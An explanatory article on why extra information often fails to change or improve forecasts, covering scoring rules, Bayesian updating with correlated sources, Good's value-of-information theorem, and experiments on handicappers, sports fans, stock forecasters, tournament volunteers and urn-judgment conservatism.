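# Why giving forecasters more information often fails to change their judgments

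## How far should new information move a forecast?

A forecast here is a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a given date, such as a 30% chance that a central bank will cut its interest rate before the end of June. Meteorologists, economists, intelligence analysts and volunteers on public forecasting websites all make such forecasts. In recent years researchers have also asked language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer written questions) to make them. Experiments on people and on language models have often found that giving forecasters more information, such as news articles, statistics, an expert's opinion or another forecaster's number, barely changes their forecasts, or changes them without making them more accurate.

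Whether an unchanged forecast is a failure depends on how far the new information should have moved it. Probability theory gives a fairly exact answer, which for much of the information forecasters receive is "hardly at all". The theory starts from the prior, which is the forecaster's probability before seeing a piece of information, and the posterior, which is the probability afterwards.

### Measuring accuracy

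The most common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. Meteorologists had argued for more than fifty years about how to grade a forecast when Brier (1950) took up the question in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

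Log loss is the main alternative. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, again averaged over questions, and lower is better. The two measures differ most in how they treat confident errors. If the event fails to happen, a forecast of 70% has a Brier score of 0.49 and a log loss of 1.20. A forecast of 99% has a Brier score of 0.98, twice as bad, and a log loss of 4.61, nearly four times as bad. Log loss has no upper limit, whereas the Brier score cannot exceed 1. Of the two best-known public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Log loss is also the basis of cross-entropy, which engineers minimise when they train a classifier, according to *The theory of proper scoring rules* in the scoringrules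 software documentation.

Both scores reward honesty. Suppose the evidence warrants a probability p and the forecaster states q. The expected Brier score is then

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term reflects how uncertain the event is given the available evidence, and the forecaster cannot change it. The second term is the penalty for stating a probability other than p, and it is zero only when q equals p.

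Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% chance occur. Calibration is easier to achieve than accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one.

These measures separate three disappointing results that have different explanations: the forecast does not move, it moves but its scores do not improve, or the forecaster becomes more confident, with probabilities nearer to 0 or 100%, but no more accurate. Leaving a forecast unchanged may be exactly right if the information contained nothing new. A forecast can move without becoming more accurate because the revisions go in random directions, or because they go in the right direction but too far. If the evidence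 warrants a move from 30% to 35% and the forecaster goes to 40%, the forecast is as far from the warranted probability as before, so the penalty term and the expected Brier score are unchanged. Confidence without accuracy shows up as poor calibration, for instance when events that a forecaster rates at 90% happen only 70% of the time, and log loss penalizes it most heavily.

### Bayes' rule in odds

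The size of a justified revision follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so that 30% is odds of 3 to 7. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. The rule is then a single multiplication:

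posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

In the central bank example, the prior probability of a cut is 30%. A newspaper then reports that a senior official favours a cut. If such reports are three times as likely to appear before a cut as before a meeting that leaves rates unchanged, multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 7 by 3 gives 9 to 7, a probability of 9/16, or about 56%.

Only the ratio matters. If a report appears before 90% of cuts and also before 90% of the meetings without a cut, the ratio is 1 and the forecast should stay at 30%, even though the first figure alone sounds like strong evidence. Length, vividness and the prestige of the source matter only to the extent that they change the ratio.

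The same evidence also moves different priors by very different amounts. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises a forecast of 50% to 75%, but it raises 95% only to about 98% and 1% only to about 3%. An observer who counts percentage points would conclude that the forecaster at 1% had ignored the news, even though that forecaster tripled the odds just as the others did. Because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, a likelihood ratio of 3 adds about 1.1 to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) wherever the forecaster began.

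### When a forecast should hardly move

The likelihood ratio for a new piece of information compares how probable that information was if the event will happen with how probable it was if the event won't. Both probabilities must take into account everything the forecaster already knows. Calculated this way, much information that looks substantial has a ratio at or near 1.

Some new information is irrelevant, like an article on the history of the central bank's building. Some is relevant but already known. An analyst who arrived at 30% partly because inflation had fallen should not revise on reading that inflation has fallen, since that would count the same fact twice. A long briefing may contain strong evidence on both sides, with likelihood ratios that multiply to about 1. Other evidence is new and relevant but weak. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts an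 example that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, gave in 1931. A card drawn from an ordinary pack lies face down, and the chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13, or 23%. An observer then notices a mark on its back and knows that only one in five of the marked cards is a court card. The new probability is 20%, so an observer who moves by three points has made full use of the mark.

Redundancy is the case that matters most in practice, because forecasters easily mistake it for corroboration. Suppose five newspapers carry the story about the official who favours a cut. If each paper had its own source, and each report were independently three times as likely before a cut as otherwise, the combined likelihood ratio would be 3⁵ = 243, and the forecast would rise from 30% to 99%. If four of the papers merely copied the first, they would have run the story whether or not a cut was coming. Each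 copy then has a likelihood ratio of 1 once the first report is known, so the forecast should stay at the 56% that the first report justifies.

Most real sources fall between these extremes. They are neither copies nor strangers to one another, and the question becomes how much a group of partly overlapping sources is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, answered it by finding the smaller number of independent sources that would be equally informative. Their model has each source estimate some quantity with an error, and it lets the errors correlate. In the simplest version every source is equally good, with error variance s², and every pair of errors has the same correlation r. The average of n such estimates has an error variance of

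s² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The average of k independent estimates has an error variance of s²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the number of independent sources to which the n correlated ones are equivalent:

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Ten sources whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. As n grows, k approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of sources is worth more than two independent ones, because averaging removes only the error peculiar to each source and not the error they all share.

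That derivation applies to estimates of a quantity, such as next year's inflation rate. In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, Kahn (2012) derived the same expression for probabilities of events. Kahn assumes that the experts' log-odds are normally distributed, with the same spread whether or not the event occurs, and measures the correlation r between experts with the outcome held fixed. If n experts are calibrated and equally good, their combined shift in log-odds from the prior is the sum of their individual shifts divided by 1 + (n − 1)r. The last column below shows the result for five reports, each of which alone would move a forecaster from 30% to 56%.

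| Correlation between sources | Five sources are worth | Ten sources are worth | Limit for any number | Forecast after five reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | none | 99% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 61% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 56% |

The correlation can determine whether the combined forecast should lie inside or outside the range of the individual ones. Suppose the prior is 50% and two calibrated experts forecast 70% and 80%. If they are independent, Kahn's rule gives a combined forecast of about 90%, higher than either of them, because each has evidence that the other lacks. If they correlate at 0.95, the answer is about 76%, a compromise between two noisy readings of nearly the same evidence. Someone who sees only the two forecasts cannot know which answer is right, because that depends on where the forecasts came from.

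*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, collects figures from earlier studies on how correlated real sources are. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their judgments correlated at 0.60 on average. The correlations ranged from 0.82 to 0.96 for economic models, from 0.76 to 0.79 for medical judgments, and from 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasts. At 0.60, the thirteen people at *Time* would be worth about 1.6 independent ones. That figure is probably too low, because the formula behind it needs the correlation between forecasters' errors. These are correlations between their judgments, which may be higher because two forecasters who both track the truth will agree for that reason alone. Still, experts in a field tend to have similar training and look at the same data, and in Broomell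 and Budescu's mathematical model, the most influential factor was how strongly the underlying pieces of evidence correlate with each other. The paper also describes a 1978 result by Robin Hogarth showing that it can be better to add a mediocre adviser who thinks differently than another excellent one who agrees with the rest.

Kahn also simulated what happens when a forecaster wrongly assumes that experts are independent. The simulations had up to ten artificial experts forecasting yes-or-no events, with correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. When the experts were independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios did as well as the full model. When they were correlated, the accuracy of that method fell steeply, and it fell further with every expert added. Averaging the probabilities wasted information when the experts were independent but matched the full model at a correlation of 0.5. This is a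 decent argument for averaging when a forecaster does not know how much the sources overlap.

The simple formula depends on the sources being equally good. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, confirmed that an additional correlated expert usually adds very little, but they also showed that Clemen and Winkler's result becomes strange as the errors approach perfect dependence. For example, if one source's errors are typically twice the size of the other's, and the two correlate at 0.99, the pair is mathematically equivalent to about thirteen independent sources as good as the better one. The second error is almost exactly double the first, so doubling the first estimate and subtracting the second cancels nearly all of the error. Nobody knows real correlations precisely enough to exploit this, and a small mistake about them would ruin the calculation.

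### Why free information should not hurt

The theory so far explains why information may be worth little. Under certain assumptions, though, information cannot be worth less than nothing to an ideally rational forecaster. The statistician I. J. Good gave the standard proof in a three-page note from 1967.

Good was responding to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer raised in 1957, and Torsell's paper describes the exchange. On one view of probability, a horse has one chance of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and a different chance given everything known about the race. Both probabilities are correct, so Ayer asked why anyone should bet on the basis of the second. Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage and Hosiasson had each worked out versions of the answer before Good did.

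The argument concerns an agent who must choose among several acts and may first make an observation at no cost. Without the observation, the agent has to pick one act and stick with it whatever the observation would have revealed. With the observation, the agent can pick the best act for each possible result. For any given result, the act picked for that result is at least as good as the single act picked in ignorance. Weight each result by its probability, add up, and the informed policy comes out at least as good overall. In symbols, where E₁, E₂ and so on are the possible results and EU(a | E) is the expected utility of act a given result E,

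Σ P(Eₖ) × max EU(a | Eₖ) ≥ max Σ P(Eₖ) × EU(a | Eₖ).

The left side is the value of looking before acting, and the right side is the value of acting at once. They are equal only when the same act is best whatever is observed.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, use the example of a bet on a horse called Red Rum that wins or loses one dollar. Suppose the bettor initially gives the bet a 30% chance of winning, and a free tip will raise that to 60% with probability 0.25 and otherwise lower it to 20%. Without the tip, the bettor declines the bet and has an expected profit of zero. With the tip, the bettor has a one in four chance of taking a bet with an expected profit of 20 cents, so the tip is worth 5 cents. If a favourable tip raised the probability only to 45%, the bettor would decline the bet in every case, and the tip would be worth nothing even though it changed the bettor's estimate.

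Ahmed and Salow spell out the theorem's assumptions. The agent must give up nothing to make the observation, including time and other opportunities. The observation must not influence the events the agent is betting on. The agent must maximise expected utility and update by conditionalization, which means moving to exactly the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. The agent must also know in advance that they will update this way, since otherwise they would have no reason to trust their later choice.

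Ahmed and Salow argue that the proof also assumes people can always tell what evidence they have received. Their counterexample is an unmarked clock face with sixty positions and a single hand. A person who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position on either side. If the hand is at 53, the person learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so the person becomes two-thirds confident that the position is even, when it is odd. The person becomes two-thirds confident of the wrong answer at every other position too. Someone who can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on "odd", or the same on "even", will always buy the losing bet after looking and would do better not to look. One objection is that a person who knew the set-up could infer from the evidence "52, 53 or 54" that the hand is at 53. Ahmed and Salow reply that this assumes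 the person knows exactly which evidence the glance supplied, which an imprecise glance may not reveal. Philosophers dispute the point, but it has little bearing on someone who reads a news article and knows what it said.

The assumptions about cost and updating are much more likely to fail in ordinary forecasting. Reading always takes attention, which counts as a cost. The guarantee also covers only what the agent expects before the observation, based on the agent's own likelihoods. A particular tip can therefore mislead a perfectly rational bettor, and a bettor who misjudges how reliable tips are can lose money by listening to them year after year without contradicting Good. If an experiment finds that forecasters do worse with more information, then apart from bad luck, either the information carried a cost or the forecasters did not update on it correctly.

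### Expected movement and expected gain

Good's argument also applies to forecasting if the act is writing down a number and the payoff is the Brier score. The best number to write is always the forecaster's current probability. Any information that could change that probability could therefore change the best act, so it has positive expected value. The size of that value depends on how much the forecaster should expect the probability to move.

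A rational forecaster's expected next forecast equals their current one, which probability theorists call the martingale property. The expected next forecast is the average of the possible posteriors, each weighted by the probability of the evidence that would produce it. Each weighted posterior is the probability that both the evidence and the event occur. Adding these up over every possible piece of evidence gives the total probability of the event, which is the prior. A forecaster who expects new information to raise their forecast on average should therefore raise it now.

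A forecast can still be more likely to fall than to rise. Suppose again that the prior probability of a rate cut is 30%, and that a certain kind of leak occurs before half of all rate cuts but before only one in seven of the meetings that leave rates unchanged. The chance of seeing a leak is 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.7 × 1/7, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, so a leak raises the forecast to 60%. The absence of a leak is also evidence, and it lowers the forecast to 20%. The forecast falls three times in four, but the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 0.30, which is equal to the prior.

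Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, draw out a consequence. They measure belief movement by squaring each revision and adding up the squares, and they measure uncertainty at probability p by p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0 and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes two lines of algebra. Write p for the prior and q for the posterior, which is not yet known. Then

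(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is already fixed, and the martingale property makes the expected value of p − q zero. Movement must therefore equal the fall in uncertainty on average.

In the leak example, the squared change is 0.09 for a move from 30% to 60% and 0.01 for a move from 30% to 20%, so expected movement is 0.25 × 0.09 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.03. Uncertainty starts at 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and becomes 0.24 after a leak or 0.16 without one. The average is 0.18, a fall of 0.03, which equals the expected movement. The two are equal only on average, and a leak actually leaves the forecaster less certain than before, since 60% is closer to an even chance than 30% is.

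Over a whole sequence of revisions, the squared changes in a forecast should add up, on average, to the reduction in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once a question resolves, so a forecast that opens at 30% should have an average total of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7), whether the news comes all at once or over months. A forecast should sometimes move even when nothing happens. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win unless a gaffe intervenes. With three weeks to go and an even chance of a gaffe each week, the politician's chances are one in eight. They rise to one in four after a quiet week and one in two after another. A forecaster who waited for news before revising would be too low after each quiet week. Economists have built statistical tests on these rules because applying them doesn't require judging how much any particular piece of news should have moved the forecast.

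In the expression for the expected Brier score, the penalty term is zero when a forecaster states the probability that the evidence warrants, so the expected score is p(1 − p), the same quantity as the uncertainty. In the example, the expected score is 0.21 before the forecaster learns about the leak and 0.18 after, so the expected improvement is also 0.03. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the expected squared movement of the forecast equals the expected improvement in accuracy. Log loss obeys a parallel rule, which Augenblick and Rabin also give, with Shannon entropy in place of p(1 − p) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of the squared revision. In the example, the expected reduction in entropy and the expected divergence are both about 0.067.

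Small justified moves bring very small gains because the gain depends on the square of the move. If information is equally likely to move a forecaster from 30% to 35% or to 25%, it improves the expected Brier score by 0.0025, from a starting value of 0.21. A move of ten points either way improves it by 0.01, and a move of twenty points by 0.04. If a forecaster correctly moves from 30% to 35%, the score improves by 0.0675 if the event happens and worsens by 0.0325 if it does not. Both changes are more than ten times the average benefit of 0.0025, so an experiment needs a great many questions to detect that benefit. A study may therefore find "no improvement" after giving forecasters mildly useful information even if they updated perfectly.

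An unjustified move can worsen a forecaster's expected score by far more than a justified one improves it. In the earlier example of five newspapers carrying one story, the evidence warrants a forecast of 56%. A forecaster who ignores the papers and stays at 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.315. One who recognises the copies and moves to 56% has an expected score of 0.246. One who counts each paper as independent and moves to 99% scores 0.429 on average, which is worse than having read nothing. The corresponding log losses are 0.83, 0.69 and 2.04.

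## Does more information make people forecast better?

In most of the laboratory experiments, people who received more information became more confident in their forecasts but barely more accurate. In a three-year forecasting tournament with thousands of participants, accuracy and confidence rose together as events unfolded. Several differences between the two settings could explain the contrast, but researchers have tested only a few.

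### More confident but hardly more accurate

Slovic (1973) described an experiment with expert handicappers, who study horses' records to predict races, in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a talk to investment researchers. *Study of Horse Handicappers*, a blog post by Big Al (2020), reproduces the passage. Slovic was mainly interested in information overload, and he expected the results to apply wherever skilled people use judgment to combine large amounts of numerical information.

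From a list of 88 variables in the charts that summarise each horse's recent races, eight handicappers each chose the five they would most want, then the 10, 20 and 40 they would want if they could have more. They predicted the first five finishers in a series of races using their five chosen variables, then revised their predictions as they received the rest. Each race had ten horses, so a random guess would find the winner 10% of the time. The Jason Collins blog's *Additional information* reports that the handicappers found the winner 17% of the time whether they had five, 10 or 40 variables, but the success rate they expected rose from 19% with five to 24% with 10 and more than 30% with 40.

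Not every handicapper matched the average. As they received more variables, three of the eight became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same, yet all eight became more confident. With so few people, the two who improved may have been lucky.

The handicappers also judged races a second time, and their two rankings often disagreed. Slovic counted how often the predicted winner changed, how often any of the five places changed, and how far the horses moved in total. On all three measures the handicappers were less consistent when they had more variables. This may partly explain why the extra variables didn't help. Even if they contained some useful information, the random error from using it erratically could have cancelled the benefit.

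The design also made large gains in accuracy unlikely. Each handicapper chose the five most important variables first, so the other 35 were ones they considered less useful, and many probably repeated information in the first five. Accuracy stayed flat, but the handicappers mistakenly treated the later variables as grounds for much more confidence.

A 1965 study by Oskamp found a similar pattern in clinical judgment. According to the Jason Collins blog, as psychologists received more information to support a diagnosis, their accuracy soon stopped improving while their confidence kept rising. A diagnosis differs from a forecast because the answer already exists, but in both cases the judge must decide how much weight to give each new detail.

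Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, reported three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of them in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). People who knew college football well predicted the winners and point margins of real games without knowing which teams were playing. They first saw six statistics for each team, such as average yards gained per game, and then received six more at a time until they had seen thirty. They made a new prediction at each of the five stages.

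They picked 63% of the winners when they had six statistics and 67% when they had thirty. Their average confidence rose more, from 68% to 79%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 5 percentage points to 12.

The formula for the expected Brier score gives a rough idea of whether these forecasts were any better overall. Suppose a participant had stated the average confidence for every game. With six statistics the expected score would be

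0.63 × 0.37 + (0.68 − 0.63)² = 0.236,

and with thirty it would be

0.67 × 0.33 + (0.79 − 0.67)² = 0.236.

Log loss would get slightly worse, rising from 0.665 to 0.673, because the extra overconfidence outweighs the gain from picking more winners. The participants' confidence must have varied between games, so their real scores would differ, but the calculation shows how people can learn something useful and still forecast no better.

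Tsai and colleagues concluded that people fail to allow for their own limited ability to use additional information. Thirty statistics contain more information than six, and a good statistical model might use most of the extra information, but a person cannot weigh thirty numbers at once. Markman adds that people turn accumulating statistics into general impressions, such as how good a team's passing attack is, and that because the statistics conflict, a longer list makes it easier to select the ones that fit a conclusion already reached. The football results are consistent with both explanations but do not show how much each contributed.

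### When added information lowers accuracy

Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, found that extra information could make forecasts worse. In four experiments, they asked people to predict the results of professional basketball games from one season. Everyone saw the teams' win records and the half-time score, and half of the participants also saw the teams' names. Participants who saw the names were less accurate, even though the names made basketball fans more confident and the fans believed the names helped them.

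A team's name probably adds very little once a forecaster has the team's record and the half-time score. An ideal forecaster would lose nothing by learning it, according to I. J. Good's theorem, but Hall and colleagues found that participants who knew the names relied less on the statistics, partly because they tended to bet on more familiar teams even when the statistics favoured the opponent. In the final experiment, which used real money, fans who knew the names earned less than fans who didn't, but believed the names had helped.

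Familiarity can be a useful guide. *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions* (Ayton, Onkal and McReynolds, 2011) compared Turkish and English students' predictions of English soccer matches. The Turkish students knew very little about English soccer and chose teams whose names or cities they recognized, yet they did about as well as the English students. Well-known teams are probably good more often than not, so familiarity helps someone who has no better information. The basketball participants had better information, but the names distracted them from it. Whether a fact helps therefore depends on what else the forecaster knows and whether they would otherwise have used that knowledge.

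### Feeling better informed about stocks

In the experiments on racing, football and basketball, the added information changed people's forecasts, if only by making them more confident. A recent experiment on share prices found no change in the average forecast. In *Information Illusion*, Oehler, Horn and Wendt (2025) asked 196 undergraduates in business administration to forecast the prices of three stocks three months ahead. For each stock, the students gave a best estimate, an upper limit they thought the price had at most a 5% chance of exceeding, and a corresponding lower limit. The researchers used these answers to calculate the return each student expected and how uncertain the student was. The three most accurate students in each of four groups won €20, €15 and €10 for each stock.

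The stocks came with different amounts of information:

- **Low:** a price chart and the past returns of the stock and the market.
- **Medium:** the same, plus figures from the company's accounts, such as book value, total assets and operating profit.
- **High:** all of this, plus the number of employees, the location of the headquarters, foreign branches, and general statements such as a reminder that demand can affect share prices.

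Students also rated, from 0 to 10, how fully they had received the relevant information they needed. The average rating was 4.04 for the low level, 5.19 for the medium level and 5.71 for the high level, and all the differences were statistically significant. But their forecasts did not differ significantly. The average expected return was −0.22% for the low level, −0.66% for the medium level and −0.39% for the high level, and the uncertainty implied by the students' limits was 7.3%, 7.1% and 7.5%. After the three months, Oehler and colleagues found no difference in accuracy either. The 39 students with stock market experience also felt better informed without changing their forecasts.

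Oehler and colleagues call the extra material placebic information, meaning that it made the students feel better informed without helping them forecast. Unlike the handicappers and football experts, the students did not become more confident in the usual sense, since the ranges around their estimates stayed about as wide. They also became slightly more pessimistic about winning a prize. Their average expected winnings fell from €3.88 with the least information to €3.41 with the most, although both figures were far above the €0.75 that Oehler and colleagues calculated for a fair game. The fall came mainly from students who had scored lower on a separate test of overconfidence. Oehler and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that students had to beat their rivals to win a prize and expected those rivals to make better use of the added facts.

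Individual students may have used the extra information even though the average forecasts were identical. An average can stay the same while some forecasts rise and others fall, and the researchers compared forecasts of different stocks, so no student forecast the same stock before and after receiving more facts. Individual forecasts varied more at the higher information levels, with a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points at the low level, 10.1 at the medium level and 10.6 at the high level. However, the low-information stock always came first and had a flat price history, while the other two had been rising or falling. Past trends influenced the students' expectations, so the wider spread may have nothing to do with the amount of information.

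It is also unclear whether the students should have changed their forecasts. According to the efficient market hypothesis, share prices already reflect public information. If that is right, the number of employees or last quarter's profit has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for someone who can see the current price. Oehler and colleagues note that their results fit this hypothesis. The test of accuracy was also weak, because each student forecast only three stocks over a single three-month period, which is far too few outcomes to detect a small benefit. The clearest finding is that students felt better informed when they had more material, even though they made no measurable use of it.

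### A tournament in which accuracy rose

The strongest evidence that people can forecast better as they learn more comes from a tournament sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made on 344 questions. The volunteers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, one of five competing research groups, and answered questions such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers at any time. Most spent several hours a week reading the news and researching the questions.

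Forecasters gave a probability for every possible outcome of a question. Moore and colleagues treated the highest probability as the forecaster's confidence and checked how often that outcome occurred. Average confidence was 65.4% and average accuracy was 63.3%, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, compared with an average of about 9 in previous studies. The most accurate volunteers, known as superforecasters, do not account for the smaller gap, because the researchers excluded them from the analysis once the project had identified them after the first year.

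Accuracy rose from 57.0% in the first month of the tournament to 76.1% in the last month of the third year, while confidence rose from 59.0% to 76.4%. These figures are not directly comparable because the questions changed, so Moore and colleagues also tracked forecasts on each question as its closing date approached. Accuracy and confidence both rose, and confidence stayed slightly higher throughout. By the last week of a question, the average Brier score was 0.14, about the same as the 0.13 that meteorologists achieved in an earlier study of next-day rain forecasts.

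The forecasters did much worse when they claimed certainty. They gave an outcome a 100% chance in 7.8% of forecasts, and only 84% of those outcomes happened, compared with 90% of the outcomes they rated at 95%. Forecasts of more than 95% were especially inaccurate when people made them early in the period a question was open.

This part of the study was observational, so Moore and colleagues did not give some forecasters more news than others. They point out that accuracy can rise just because time passes, as in the earlier example of the politician who only has to avoid a gaffe. Forecasters have to keep revising their forecasts to benefit from this, but they don't need to interpret difficult evidence. The rise in accuracy therefore reflects both what people learned from the news and questions becoming easier, and we can't tell from the published averages how much each contributed.

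### What could explain the difference

One likely explanation is the kind of information people received. The football experts' thirty statistics all described the teams' past games. Many of them overlapped, and none could help predict an injury or a lucky bounce in the next game. They could remove only a little uncertainty, so even a perfect forecaster would have gained little from them. Tournament forecasters could learn about events that happened after their first forecast, such as a vote or a resignation, and such news can settle a question almost completely. But none of these studies tested this explanation by giving comparable people the same questions with either a fixed file of background facts or a stream of news.

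The closest evidence comes from three studies in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, in which people estimated uncertain quantities and had varying control over how much information they collected first. Those who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a disposition to consider evidence against one's own view, collected more information, and people who collected more performed better. The benefit depended on whether the information predicted the outcome. People who choose to collect more may also be better at using it, so the studies do not show that giving everyone else the same information would have helped them as much.

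How predictable an event is affects accuracy, but it cannot fully explain the overconfidence. Earlier research has found that people are more overconfident on difficult questions, and picking one winner from ten horses is difficult. But Slovic's handicappers were nearly calibrated with five variables and became overconfident only as they received more, up to 40, although the races were just as hard to predict. The tournament forecasters were also nearly calibrated, and their questions were not easy, since the sponsor had tried to exclude those whose answers looked more than 90% certain.

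Moore and colleagues tested two explanations, training and teamwork. They randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training explained how to think in probabilities and warned specifically about overconfidence.

| Group | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
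| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, mostly by making them less confident, and the effect lasted through the forecasting year. Teamwork mainly improved accuracy, and its effect on overconfidence was less certain because untrained teams and untrained individuals did not differ significantly. Neither treatment can be the main reason why the tournament differed from the laboratory, because even untrained people who worked alone were overconfident by only 4.3 points, and the effects of both treatments stayed about the same over time.

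Feedback might also explain why the forecasters were well calibrated. They regularly saw their Brier scores and leaderboard rankings, whereas most people who make predictions never learn how well they did. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* cites evidence that extensive practice with clear and immediate feedback can reduce overconfidence. However, every forecaster in the tournament received feedback, so Moore and colleagues could not compare them with a group that received none. If people had learned from their scores, those with three years of experience should have been better calibrated than those with one, but they weren't. Forecasters were well calibrated from the start. Knowing that their forecasts will be scored may make people more cautious before any scores arrive, but the tournament did not test this.

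There is little evidence that financial incentives help forecasters use extra information. The volunteers received $150 or $250 a year if they stayed to the end and made at least 25 forecasts, however accurate they were, so their only reward for being right was a better place on the leaderboard. The students in Oehler and colleagues' study could win money for accuracy, but extra information did not help them. The basketball fans in Hall and colleagues' study also had money at stake, and they did worse when they knew the teams' names. Payment for accuracy was therefore not enough by itself, although none of these studies randomly varied the size of the reward.

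Tournament forecasters also had more freedom than the football experts, who had to make a prediction at every stage using statistics that someone else had selected. The tournament forecasters chose their own reading and which questions to answer, and on average they answered 65 of 344. Anyone who skipped a question received the median score of their group or team, so it made sense to answer only when they expected to do better than that. These volunteers were also unusually well educated (26% had doctorates), and they had to consider every possible outcome before giving a probability. Moore and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this way of asking improves calibration, but they used it with everyone, so they could not measure its effect.

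Moore and colleagues suggest that confidence may also have kept pace with accuracy because forecasters find it easier to compare their knowledge of a question with what they knew last month than with what other people know. Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise, which in the second year were relative to other forecasters, had little relation to their accuracy or calibration. The laboratory results make it doubtful that this explanation is sufficient, because the handicappers and football experts could also compare what they knew at each stage with what they had known before, yet they greatly overestimated how much the new information had improved their predictions.

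## Why do people move too little, or too much?

The experiments on sports and share prices could not show exactly how far each new fact should have moved a prediction, because nobody knows the likelihood ratio of, for example, a team's passing yards. To find out whether people give evidence too little or too much weight, psychologists devised tasks in which the right answer can be calculated.

### Conservatism

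In *Conservatism in a Simple Probability Inference Task* (1966), Phillips and Edwards asked people to judge which container an experimenter was drawing from. *Conservatism in Human Information Processing*, a 1968 chapter by Edwards, describes the version that became the standard example. One urn holds 70% red balls and 30% blue, and the other holds 30% red and 70% blue. The experimenter picks an urn at random and draws 12 balls, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How likely is it that this is the mostly red urn?

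The two urns start out equally likely. A red ball is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red urn as from the other, and a blue ball is 3/7 times as likely, so the four blue balls cancel four of the red ones. The combined likelihood ratio is (7/3)⁴, or about 29.6, which gives a probability of about 97% that the urn is the mostly red one. Edwards reported that people typically answer between 70% and 80%, although a single red ball would be enough to justify 70%.

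Edwards called this conservatism, and estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation warranted. The cause was harder to establish. People might underestimate how much one ball reveals, or they might judge each ball correctly and then combine them badly. They might also dislike writing down numbers near 100%, which would produce the same answers even if they reasoned perfectly.

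### Separating the prior from the evidence

A person can also go wrong by misusing the prior. Researchers separate this error from misuse of the evidence with a regression that the economist David Grether used in 1980:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio.

In Bayes' rule, the weight on the prior (a) and the weight on the evidence (b) both equal 1. If b is below 1, the person underreacts to the evidence, as Edwards's participants did. If a is below 1, the person underweights the prior, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

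Base-rate neglect can look like overreaction. In the central bank example, a report with a likelihood ratio of 3 should raise the forecast from 30% to 56%. Someone who gives the prior full weight (a = 1) but the report half weight (b = 0.5) moves only to 43%. Someone who gives the prior half weight and the report full weight moves to 66%, and so appears to overreact even though they weighed the report correctly. Someone who gives both half weight moves to 53%, which is nearly right because the two errors partly cancel. Experimenters therefore can't infer a person's weights from one forecast, and have to vary the prior and the evidence separately.

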